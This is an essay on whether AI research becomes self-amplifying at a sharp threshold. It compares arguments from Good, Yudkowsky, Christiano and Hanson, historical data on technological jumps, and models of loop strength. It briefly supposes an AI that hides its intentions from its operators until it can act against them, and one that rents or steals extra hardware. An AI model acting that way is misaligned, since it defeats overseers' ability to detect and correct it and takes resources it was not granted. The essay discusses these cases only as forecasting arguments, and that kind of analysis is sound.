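# Is There a Sharp Threshold at Which AI Capability Becomes Self-Amplifying?

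## What self-amplification means and where a threshold could lie

Self-amplification is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems do part of the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research or do it better. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design a better machine still. He wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky (2013) quotes this passage in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and then questions it. Writers since Good have also called the process recursive self-improvement, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that they use the term inconsistently. Some apply it to any technology that helps to improve itself, others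 only to one that does so with no people involved.

### The loop and how to measure it

AI progress comes from more computing power and better software. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use "software" to mean nearly everything other than hardware, from training methods to the choice of data. Self-amplification works through software. An AI system writes code and runs experiments, some of which reveal a way to train an equally capable model with less computation. The company developing it uses that method to train its next model, which is more capable and so runs more experiments or chooses better ones.

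Part of this already happens. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. People still chose most of the goals, and the company found Claude much weaker at choosing goals than at carrying out a well-specified experiment.

Most technologies have feedback loops, so the existence of one proves little. Engineers, for example, have used computers to design computers for decades. The question is how strong the loop is. Economists use the term elasticity for the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by one percent and the others stay the same. If a laboratory takes on one percent more researchers and makes half a percent more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries to researchers is 0.5. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse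 of the training computation needed to reach a given capability, so it triples when a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the computation. Cunningham and colleagues use the early language model GPT-2 as a yardstick. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match its score at predicting text by a factor of 700.

Loop strength is the further gain in AI research ability that each unit of gain produces, after accounting for research getting harder. Gains grow from round to round when loop strength is above one and shrink when it is below one. Loop strength rises as better AI increases research output and falls as easy discoveries run out. It is also lower when potential gains are lost before they reach a successor system. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes this loss in its model, as the share of each potential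 gain that survives checking, integration and training. Even a fully autonomous AI researcher would have a low share if most of its results failed evaluation.

Self-sustaining acceleration means AI progress that would keep speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs were held fixed. This condition matters because those inputs are growing, and faster hiring or chip-buying could speed up progress even if the feedback loop, in which AI helps research better AI, were weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year.

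### Growth that fades, holds steady or accelerates

Eth and Davidson use a toy model to show the possible kinds of growth. In the model, AI does all the research, the hardware never changes, and all progress consists of research papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling then takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third takes eighteen papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress continues but slows, with each doubling taking 50% longer than the last.

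If each doubling instead requires only one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1.1, and so on. This growth is faster than exponential. In the model, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months, so the model must fail at some point before then. Exponential growth lies exactly between these cases. Each doubling then takes twice as many papers as the one before, but twice as many researchers write them, so every doubling lasts two months, even though the curve looks explosive on an ordinary chart.

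Research gets harder in all these versions of the model. The outcome depends on whether the difficulty grows faster or slower than the workforce of AI researchers.

A simpler sum has the same threshold. If we measure research ability in doublings and assume that every round of development takes the same time, a first gain of one doubling leads to k doublings in the next round, k² in the round after, and so on, where k is the loop strength. For any k below one, the gains add up to 1/(1 − k) doublings.

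| Loop strength k | Total over all rounds | Gain in the fifth later round | Gain in the twentieth later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.03 | about a millionth |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 1.01 | no limit | 1.05 | 1.22 |
| 1.1 | no limit | 1.61 | 6.7 |

The total gain is 100 units when the loop strength k is 0.99 and has no limit when k is above one. The gains in the early rounds, however, change only gradually as k passes one. Even at k = 1.1, the gain in the twentieth later round is only 6.7 times the first. For k = 0.99 and k = 1.01, the totals after the first gain and five later rounds are 5.85 and 6.15, a difference of about five percent that would be hard to see in any noisy measurement. Burtsev assumes half a year between an improvement in AI and its effect on later research. At that pace, the twentieth later round arrives ten years after the first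 gain.

The sum is cruder than Eth and Davidson's toy model. When growth fades, the sum levels off at a ceiling, whereas the doublings in their model continue at longer and longer intervals. The sum also holds the loop strength, k, fixed, although it can rise as AI takes on more of the research and fall as discoveries run out.

Yudkowsky illustrates the same arithmetic with the first nuclear reactor, though he says he is not arguing by analogy. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite in stages. After each pull but the last, the neutron level rose and then flattened out, because each neutron produced, on average, fewer than one new neutron. After the last pull, the average was 1.0006, and the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. Growth was this slow because 0.6 percent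 of the neutrons emerge with a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had reached an average of 1.0006 alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. A multiplication factor above one therefore means that growth will continue, and the length of each round strongly affects how fast.

### Four things called a threshold

People who argue about a threshold in AI progress often mean different events. One is a threshold in the loop, where loop strength passes one, as in the sum above. This threshold is a property of a whole research system, including people and chips, and Burtsev does not tie it to a particular level of intelligence. In his model, the system can cross it before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be fast below the threshold if enough money, computing power and talent go in.

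Good had in mind a level of ability at which AI surpasses any person at every intellectual task. Others set the bar at artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly human competence across many kinds of work. Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement, a system able to design and develop its own successor without people, also describes a level of ability. Reaching such a level implies a runaway loop only with a further premise about returns, which Cunningham and colleagues fault Good for assuming. Even with very able machines, good ideas may run out faster than the machines' abilities grow, or a scarce input such as computing power may hold back the whole process.

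Full automation of AI research is the point at which AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company. Eth and Davidson call such AI ASARA, short for AI Systems for AI R&D Automation, and report that some analysts consider its arrival a "critical threshold". For concreteness, Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, define ASARA as AI that can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed, which amounts to 900 researchers' worth of thinking for each person replaced.

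Full automation of AI research matters because people's working hours would then stop limiting the research, but it may not be a sharp threshold. Eth and Davidson expect AI to automate most research tasks before it automates all of them, with progress speeding up along the way. Full automation also doesn't have to coincide with a threshold in the loop. The toy model's fading case involves no people. Conversely, Burtsev's model allows a loop strength above one in a laboratory that still employs researchers, provided that they check the AI's results and pass them on efficiently.

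A jump in the trajectory, finally, is a visible, sudden rise in the level or pace of capability. Outsiders would notice this event first, but it is poor evidence about the loop, since a large new stock of chips or one lucky discovery could also cause it. Companies still have to base their safety rules on something they can observe. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and can plausibly attribute the difference to AI. Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI systems, but she took no part in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). She concludes from that assessment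 that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. A company could cross it with a loop strength still below one, because a fading loop can add a good deal of progress before it fades.

### Why human culture is the usual comparison

Nobody has watched an AI research loop run for long, so the usual comparison is with an older process in which gains in knowledge led to further gains. That process is human cumulative culture, in which knowledge and technique build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent alone. Derex (2026), in *Cumulative Culture*, describes the mechanism as a ratchet. Somebody finds an improvement, others copy it, and the next improvement starts from there. Other animals also learn from one another, and some researchers see the beginnings of accumulation in chimpanzee tool use, but the cases put forward so far typically lack the sustained growth in complexity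 seen in human technology. The size of this gap suggests that accumulation may have begun to feed on itself at some point in the human past, as AI research would at a threshold.

Culture is also useful to study because its long record includes failures. Tasmania's population lost complex tools, and researchers who study the case suspect that demographic changes were to blame, since a small or isolated group has few experts to learn from and a skill can die with them. Accumulation therefore depends on the number of people and on transmission fidelity, the probability that a learner acquires a trait intact from someone who has it. Researchers can model both to see whether loss turns into growth abruptly or gradually. Yudkowsky draws a bolder lesson from human history. People developed farming, science and computers without being able to reinvest the gains in larger or faster brains. AI can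 make that kind of investment in itself, so he expects its growth curve to be much steeper than the human one.

### Three positions

All sides can accept the arithmetic of the loop, but they disagree about how loop strength changes as AI improves and what an observer would see when it does. On the sharp-threshold view, AI research becomes self-amplifying abruptly, at or near the point where AI can do all of it, and far more capable systems follow within months or a few years. On the gradual view, which Yudkowsky attributes in rough outline to the economist Robin Hanson, AI takes over the work piece by piece and progress speeds up gradually, with no point at which its character changes. Burtsev's paper supports a position between them, in which loop strength rises above 1 at a definite point but the change may not be visible until many rounds later.

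## The case for a sharp threshold

People who expect a sharp threshold still build on Good's 1965 argument. A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Since it would be the best machine people could design, it could design one better than itself. That machine would be an even better designer, so the same reasoning would apply to it. Good thought it more likely than not that the first such machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his argument is only about what happens once the machine exists.

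The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, examined the argument premise by premise. The first round of improvement follows almost from the definitions. Every later round depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If that holds and each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, intelligence multiplies by a hundred within 49 generations. If instead a gain of 10 percent leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on, the total gain is only about 21 percent, even over endless generations. Good's "unquestionably" is therefore too strong, because a machine can be a better designer than its makers and still gain less than they did if the next improvement is much harder to find.

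Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but he doubts that they would prevent one. He argues that small differences in design ability can have large results, citing Alan Turing, whose abilities made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. The example shows how much talent matters when big discoveries remain to be made. But the thesis is about successors, and the example is little evidence about whether Turing's successors, who had computers to help them, found the next discovery as easy.

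The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured, because a thesis that holds on one scale will fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Chalmers therefore offers a version that does not rely on general intelligence. It requires one ability, such as programming, to amplify itself and the other abilities people care about to rise with it.

Yudkowsky thinks Good set the starting point of the intelligence explosion much too high. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any ability to do computer science, and a machine could be excellent at AI research while remaining poor at other tasks, such as persuading people. The threshold would then be skill at AI research rather than general superiority. His upper limit for the starting point is an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, running faster and in many copies, and he expects the explosion to begin well before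 that.

### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky uses the comparison with Fermi's reactor to argue that earlier experience might give no warning of a threshold. Fermi had calculated that the pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky points out that someone without Fermi's theory would have expected 57 layers to behave much like 56. Yet raising the multiplication factor by about a tenth of a percent, from 0.9994 to 1.0006, is enough to make the reaction self-sustaining.

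Yudkowsky used the same point against Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects AI that is mediocre at self-improvement to come before AI that is great at it. In their written debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky accepted this order but suggested that the two might be only a month, or even an hour, apart.

In another essay, *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he argues that once an AI uses its improvements to improve itself further, progress should either peter out or speed up. He considers steady growth at a pace people could follow improbable, because diminishing returns would have to cancel the feedback almost exactly. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because growth also looks steady for a long time when the cancellation is slightly less exact, as in the sum set out earlier.

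Yudkowsky still expects a jump in the trajectory, because he thinks loop strength will rise well above one and the rounds will be short. He likens software improvements to the neutrons that a splitting atom releases immediately, because an AI can use better code at once, whereas better chips must first be manufactured. To show how much the length of a round matters, he compares an investment that returns 100 times the stake in a year with one that returns 1.001 times the stake in an hour. If reinvested every hour, the second grows about 6,300-fold in a year.

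AI companies are nowhere near hourly rounds of improvement. Eth and Davidson note that training each new generation of AI could take months, though they expect better algorithms to shorten training runs.

A more basic difficulty with the comparison is that a reactor's multiplication factor hardly changes while it runs, whereas research uses up its easy discoveries. Fermi's pile used up almost none of its uranium in 28 minutes, and each fission worked like the one before. Yudkowsky conceded in 2008 that an AI can't apply the same software improvement to the same line of code twice and has to invent a new one each time.

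If the loop strength in the earlier sum starts at 1.1 but rising difficulty lowers it by two percent every round, it drops below one in the sixth round. The gains peak at 1.3 doublings per round and then shrink, and the total comes to about 18 doublings, where a fixed 1.1 would have given no limit. Rising difficulty rules out endless growth in this example but still allows a very large burst, since 18 doublings multiply research ability more than 250,000 times. The first eleven doublings take eight rounds after the initial gain, which is four years if a round lasts six months and eight weeks if it lasts a week.

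Difficulty could rise much faster than that. Yudkowsky describes a "fizzle" in which performance grows only with the logarithm of the work done. With logarithms to base ten, 1,000 units of work yield 3 units of improvement, and adding those 3 to the next effort raises the yield to only 3.001. He suspects that returns this poor are typical of brute-force search. The chess computer Deep Blue needed exponentially more computation for each step up in playing strength, while human players seem to improve roughly in proportion to the hours they study, because they learn the regularities of the game. He also sees no reason for easy improvements to run out just as machines reach human level, and he thinks the evolution from apes to humans showed no such slowdown.

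These replies count against the view that AI will hit a barrier to progress at human level. They don't show that loop strength is above one, because difficulty could rise smoothly and still outpace the gains.

### The missing piece

A jump could also come from the way abilities fit together. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky suggests that general intelligence may resemble a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added". Laboratories could then make steady technical progress for years before their systems suddenly became much more capable. His candidate for the last gear is the ability to do AI theory. An AI would need to be able to rewrite the standard AI textbook, which takes more than the ability to edit its own code.

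He developed the point in the exchange with Christiano, arguing that a system with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95 percent of the final system's ability. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, contained little that was new, yet it broke the trend in playing strength. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but none of the prototypes flew at a fifth of its speed.

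These cases show that performance can jump even when parts accumulate steadily. But Yudkowsky picked them because performance jumped, so they don't show how often that happens. He was also careful about the evolutionary version of the argument. Evolution can't have built a brain that worked only once its last part was in place, because every ancestor had to function, and he called the evidence from apes and humans only a light suggestion.

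The obvious candidate for a missing piece in today's systems is good research judgement. Anthropic found Claude far better at carrying out a specified experiment than at choosing goals. If that judgement arrived all at once, systems could suddenly make use of a great deal of ability they already have. But it may improve as gradually as coding has, in which case there would be no single missing piece to add.

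Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, suggest that the missing piece is instead introspection, meaning a system's capacity to simulate its own operations and direct changes at them. They treat it as the language-model equivalent of the "critical size" of complexity, an idea that von Neumann began to work on in the late 1940s. He held that machines below this size can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complex ones, so that the process "can become explosive". As evidence that current models lack introspection, Zhang and colleagues cite what happens when a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answers. The gains level off after a few rounds, and without outside feedback the revisions often make its reasoning worse.

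That evidence concerns models working only from their own output. The loop inside an AI company includes experiments, benchmark scores and new training runs, which all provide outside feedback. Human researchers have improved AI for decades without being able to simulate it in their heads, so an AI researcher may not need that ability either.

### Speed and copies

The modern argument depends less on any special ability. Full automation would free research from the limits of people's working hours and from its dependence on a few talented people. Tom Davidson, in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, estimates that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations today. A company with an AI as good as them could run thousands or millions of copies, depending on how many chips it had.

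Eth and Davidson distinguish a large increase in the pace of research when the copies start work from continuing acceleration afterwards, which requires a loop strength above one. The initial increase alone could produce a visible jump in the trajectory, even if the loop then faded. Neither requires a discontinuous leap in what AI can do, since Eth and Davidson assume only ordinary software improvements that feed back into research.

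Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) quantify this in *Takeoff Forecast*, assuming that a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027 and that the computing power for training stays fixed. Such a system does the coding work of a company's best engineer 30 times as fast, and with 5 percent of its computing power the company can run 30 copies for every human researcher. The table gives their median estimates.

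| Stage | Speed-up of software progress | Time to the next stage with human researchers only | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

In this forecast, each stage is harder than the last and would take human researchers about five times as long. Progress still accelerates because the speed-up grows fivefold, then tenfold, then eightfold. If the speed-up stayed at 25, the last two steps would take about four and a half years instead of nine months. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they relied substantially on intuitive judgment, and their 80 percent range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. They published a revised model in December 2025.

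At the first stage, they expect a superhuman coder to make coding about 100 times faster but software progress only five times faster, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to choose them.

Yudkowsky, who expects a jump, doubts how much copying an AI would achieve. He writes in *Hard Takeoff* that four chimpanzees don't add up to one human, and that a thousand scientists who read one another's papers don't equal a single mind that has absorbed all those papers. He puts more weight on enlarging one system. He imagines an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it has already planned, and that then rents or steals far more hardware. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times faster, the fifty years would shrink to five, and every later improvement would run on the larger system. This was a natural worry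 in 2008, when AI projects were small. A leading company's models now run in huge data centres, so there is much less room for a sudden expansion on that scale.

### Observations that would count against the view

Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky predicts that it won't, because he thinks regulation and slow adoption will keep the economy on trend until AI is powerful enough to bypass them. A four-year doubling driven by AI would be strong evidence against him. Ordinary growth before AI reaches that level would prove little, since slow adoption alone could explain it.

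A long period of mediocre self-improvement would also count against the view. One may already have begun at Anthropic, where people were still choosing most of the goals many months after Claude had begun to contribute. This is hard to reconcile with a gap of a month or an hour between mediocre and great self-improvement. A defender can answer that AI counts as self-improving only when it works without people, so the gap should be measured from full automation. In that case, there would be strong evidence against the view if AI replaced every human researcher at a leading company and progress over the next two or three years sped up no more than the extra chips could explain.

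Forecasters can get some evidence sooner. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky considers the claim that chip design was already recursive because chip engineers used computers. He asks how much their progress would slow if they used computers from ten years earlier, and how much it would speed up if they had computers from ten years in the future. An AI company could test the first question on its own research by giving some teams its newest model and others a model from a year earlier. If the teams with the newer model made discoveries only slightly faster, and the difference stayed small with each new generation of models, better AI would be adding little to AI research.

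## The case for gradual acceleration

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argues that weaker AI systems will have transformed the world before very powerful AI exists, and his dispute with Yudkowsky is mostly about this earlier period. He reasons that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, and that a somewhat worse version of a very capable AI would have almost as big an impact. AI that doubles the pace of research progress should therefore arrive well before AI that multiplies it by ten. He thinks this kind of argument has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. He considers the leap from chimpanzees to humans the best argument on the other side, but a weak one, because evolution was not selecting for usefulness.

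The case depends on many people trying to build such systems and gaining from partial success. In a passage he later discussed with Yudkowsky, Christiano imagines a company that can raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world. Six months earlier, he reasons, someone could have raised half as much, trained a weaker AI that still transformed the world, and made enormous profits. He responds similarly to the idea of a missing piece. If generality makes AI far more useful, designers will accept slower or costlier systems to get it, so it should first appear in systems that are still weak.

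Yudkowsky replies that a near miss often earns nothing. He knows of no cryptocurrency that had 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions. Christiano answers that large improvements are easier in fields where people have spent little, and that AI will have received trillions of dollars in research funding before it becomes transformative. His argument is therefore weakest if the decisive idea is in an area that large companies have neglected.

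Christiano expects AI to overtake human researchers when its contribution is about as large as theirs. Suppose people produce 100 units of progress a year, and AI's contribution starts at 12.5 units and doubles annually. Total progress in successive years is then 112.5, 125, 150, 200, 300 and 500 units. AI draws level in the fourth year, and the total grows by half in the year after that. Progress accelerates sharply, but AI visibly helps for several years before it draws level. In 2021, Christiano guessed that AI's impact would take about a year to double at the crossover, rather than weeks.

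Coding has followed this pattern fairly well. In the same debate, he called OpenAI's early coding model Codex "still not useful" and predicted a series of slightly better assistants, while Yudkowsky expected various jumps. Assistants improved over several years before AI wrote most of Anthropic's code, although most of the rise in AI's share of that code took only about fifteen months.

### Slow takeoff can be fast

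Christiano defines his "slow takeoff" view as the prediction that world output will double in four years before it first doubles in one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one requires 100 percent. At 3 percent a year, doubling takes more than 23 years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, which would allow an earlier test, when growth reaches about 9 percent a year. The same article reports that he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

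Calling a gradual takeoff "slow" is misleading. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* points out that a smooth takeoff may take less calendar time than an abrupt one. Useful early systems can help build later ones sooner. Christiano suggested to Yudkowsky that once AI had doubled the speed of the whole field, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into a year. His gradual path can therefore include a loop strength above one and very rapid change at the end.

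### Many small contributions

In *How deviant recent AI progress lumpiness*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson cites a large literature finding that most of the value of innovation usually lies in many small advances. A team that found one very large advance, or "lump", might jump far ahead of its rivals. If such lumps are rare, each team depends mostly on improvements made elsewhere and has trouble pulling away. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson judges it unlikely that one small system will improve itself until it takes over the world, because innovation is rarely that lumpy.

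His essay *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) lists three things that are each rare in technology: a very lumpy advance, a technique that improves abilities broadly, and a powerful technique that one project keeps secret for long. If each had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. One reader objected that the first two probably go together, since an ability to self-improve would bring fast progress. If every broad technique were lumpy, the chance would rise to one in a hundred.

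Hanson's evidence is more relevant to whether one project could pull far ahead of the others than to whether the whole field could accelerate. Thousands of small improvements could still push loop strength above one if AI made most of them and each helped with the next. The field is also more concentrated than his argument suggests. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* describes the two or three laboratories with the best models consolidating into an oligopoly, though it too concludes that self-improvement will not lead to a fast takeoff.

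### Jumps in past technologies

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship size to chess programs. The researchers gathered around ninety suggestions from online questions, personal contacts and a public bounty (AI Impacts, *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*) and pursued those for which they could find data. Because they were looking for jumps, jumps are probably more common in their sample than in technology in general.

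They measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it delivered at once. In their example, a quantity has been growing by two units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years. A jump of at least 100 years counted as large. It counted as robust if a researcher judged that it clearly broke an established trend.

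The search found 63 events that put some trend more than ten years ahead. Ten of them caused jumps that were both large and robust.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 |
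| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
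| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. On average, these jumps accounted for 14 percent of a trend's total progress. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) concludes that jumps are more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

These technological jumps had different causes. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that large was a good idea. It ran at a loss for years. Germany may have been able to build something like the Paris Gun earlier but had no reason to until it wanted to frighten people in Paris. Nuclear weapons combined newly discovered physics, a huge investment and a chain reaction that needs a critical mass.

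The transatlantic flight is the most instructive case for AI. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 was already about as fast as the best ocean liners, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. By 1919, when aircraft could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic, they were four times as fast as a liner. Steady progress in the speed and range of aircraft therefore appeared as a jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Grace thinks observers could have foreseen the similar jump that came with missiles by following the trend in rockets.

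Some of the findings favour Christiano. Jumps were concentrated in product features, such as a ship's size, that were not the main point of the activity. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps of more than ten years, against 0.7 for the other 22. Neither AI trend contained a jump of that size. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018 and overtook the best human players during that time. The image-recognition record is much weaker evidence because it covers only three years.

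Other findings give the gradual view less support. Grace noticed a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. If that quick observation holds up, a jump often marks the start of faster growth. The size of a jump also depends on the curve that researchers expect. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the accelerating curve that naval ship sizes seemed to follow. A self-amplifying technology could produce a similar curve and seem to jump when it was only accelerating.

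The study also leaves out the moment when something first becomes possible. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* excludes measures that rise from zero, because every such measure has to start somewhere. Fully automated AI research would be a new start of this kind. The 38 trends also include no technology that did a growing share of its own development, so they are a better guide to ordinary invention than to AI that does AI research.

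### Capability and its effects

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) present a recent form of the gradual view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of social transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and researchers found quicker ways to test drugs. The position builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

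This claim is about effects, so we can infer little from it about when loop strength passes one. A company can use a model to improve its successor without waiting for hospitals or regulators to change. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. Narrow capabilities could enter self-sustaining acceleration while the economy grew much as before, perhaps because many other tasks lack good training data. Christiano's measure would then not detect the acceleration, since it relies on world output.

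Kapoor and colleagues also question the strength of the self-improvement loop, citing a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers by leading AI agents. If the best improvements come from open-ended work, agents' poor performance on it keeps the loop weak. But a long series of small, easily checked improvements could strengthen a company's loop even if its agents' papers still failed review. Kapoor and colleagues take self-improvement seriously enough that they plan to repeat the tests regularly.

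### A loop that fades

In another version of the gradual view, loop strength never passes one, and progress slows unless companies keep adding people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this "fizzling out". They cite evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing steadily. They roughly estimate that the loop for AI is below the self-sustaining level, although it appears to be getting stronger.

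A loop that passes the threshold can also fall back below it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost to 55 percent and raises overall efficiency 1.8-fold. Even making it free would only double overall efficiency, because the other process would still cost the same. Some improvements also have a natural limit. If the low-level code that runs on the chips is already at half its maximum efficiency, it can improve only twofold. Cunningham and colleagues think such uneven progress is likely to cause temporary "growth spurts".

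### Where smooth progress could turn abrupt

Christiano's second premise, that a slightly worse system has almost as much impact, fails when success is all or nothing. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that wants to act against its operators. It has reason to wait while it can hide only 95 percent of what its actions mean and to act once it can hide everything, so a small gain in ability could cause a large change in behaviour.

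Long research projects may have a milder threshold of this kind. Suppose a project takes 100 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes less than 1 percent of projects. At 99 percent it finishes 37 percent, and at 99.9 percent about 90 percent. Whether this change looks sudden depends on how quickly reliability improves. People can also correct a less reliable AI's mistakes, so it would still speed up research, as Christiano expects.

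He concedes one route to an abrupt takeoff. He thinks a hard takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its capabilities, and then one day began to use it. Strict security rules could have this effect if a company used them to keep capable agents out of its research for a year or two and then lifted the rules. The agents' contribution would then arrive all at once, even if their capabilities had improved gradually.

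### What would tell against gradual acceleration

Christiano's prediction would be wrong if world output doubled in one year without first doubling over four years, but that evidence would come too late to help forecasters. Evidence from inside a company could come sooner. His account of the crossover would be wrong if AI's contribution to research grew from negligible to larger than the human staff's within a few weeks, at a company that already used AI wherever it helped. Hanson's argument would be weaker if a single discovery put one company years ahead and its rivals could not copy it.

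A jump in capability alone would not contradict Kapoor and colleagues' claim. Rapid change in heavily regulated work, such as drug approval, would be strong evidence against it if the change came soon after AI became capable of the work and without any reform of the institutions involved. The fading-loop view would be hard to defend if progress kept speeding up over several generations of models at a company whose staff and computing power had stopped growing. A single burst would not be enough, because a growth spurt could explain it.

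## The case for a threshold that is crossed without a visible jump

On the third view, loop strength can cross a threshold while the pace of progress hardly changes, so a smooth speed-up in AI progress doesn't show that there is no threshold. The mathematics comes from two 2026 models.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues start with algorithmic efficiency, which they call A. Suppose A is 100 and research adds 50 in a year, so A grows by 50 percent. When A reaches 200, research has to add 100 a year to keep growth at 50 percent. To keep growth from slowing while staff and computing power are held fixed, a one percent rise in A must raise the yearly addition by at least one percent, an elasticity of at least one.

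A rise in A affects the yearly addition in two ways. Existing algorithms can make new ones easier or harder to find, and d stands for this direct effect, the elasticity of the addition to A. Better algorithms also make AI models more capable, and more capable models find more improvements. Let c be the elasticity of capability to A, and s the elasticity of the yearly addition to capability. Along this path the effects multiply. If c is 1.5 and s is 0.3, algorithms that are one percent better bring 1.5 percent more capability and 0.45 percent more discoveries. Acceleration sustains itself when

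d + s × c > 1

If d is 0.4, the sum is 0.85. Growth falls from 50 percent a year to 45 percent by the time A has doubled, and it keeps falling. If the sum is exactly one, growth stays at 50 percent, which is ordinary exponential growth. If s rises to 0.5, the sum is 1.15. Growth then reaches about 55 percent by the time A has doubled, and it keeps rising even without new staff or chips.

The difference between 45 and 55 percent is small compared with the uncertainty about the current pace of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates for the whole training process that range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year.

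The sum differs from loop strength, but both pass one at the same point. As long as d is below one, the condition can also take the form

s × c / (1 − d) > 1

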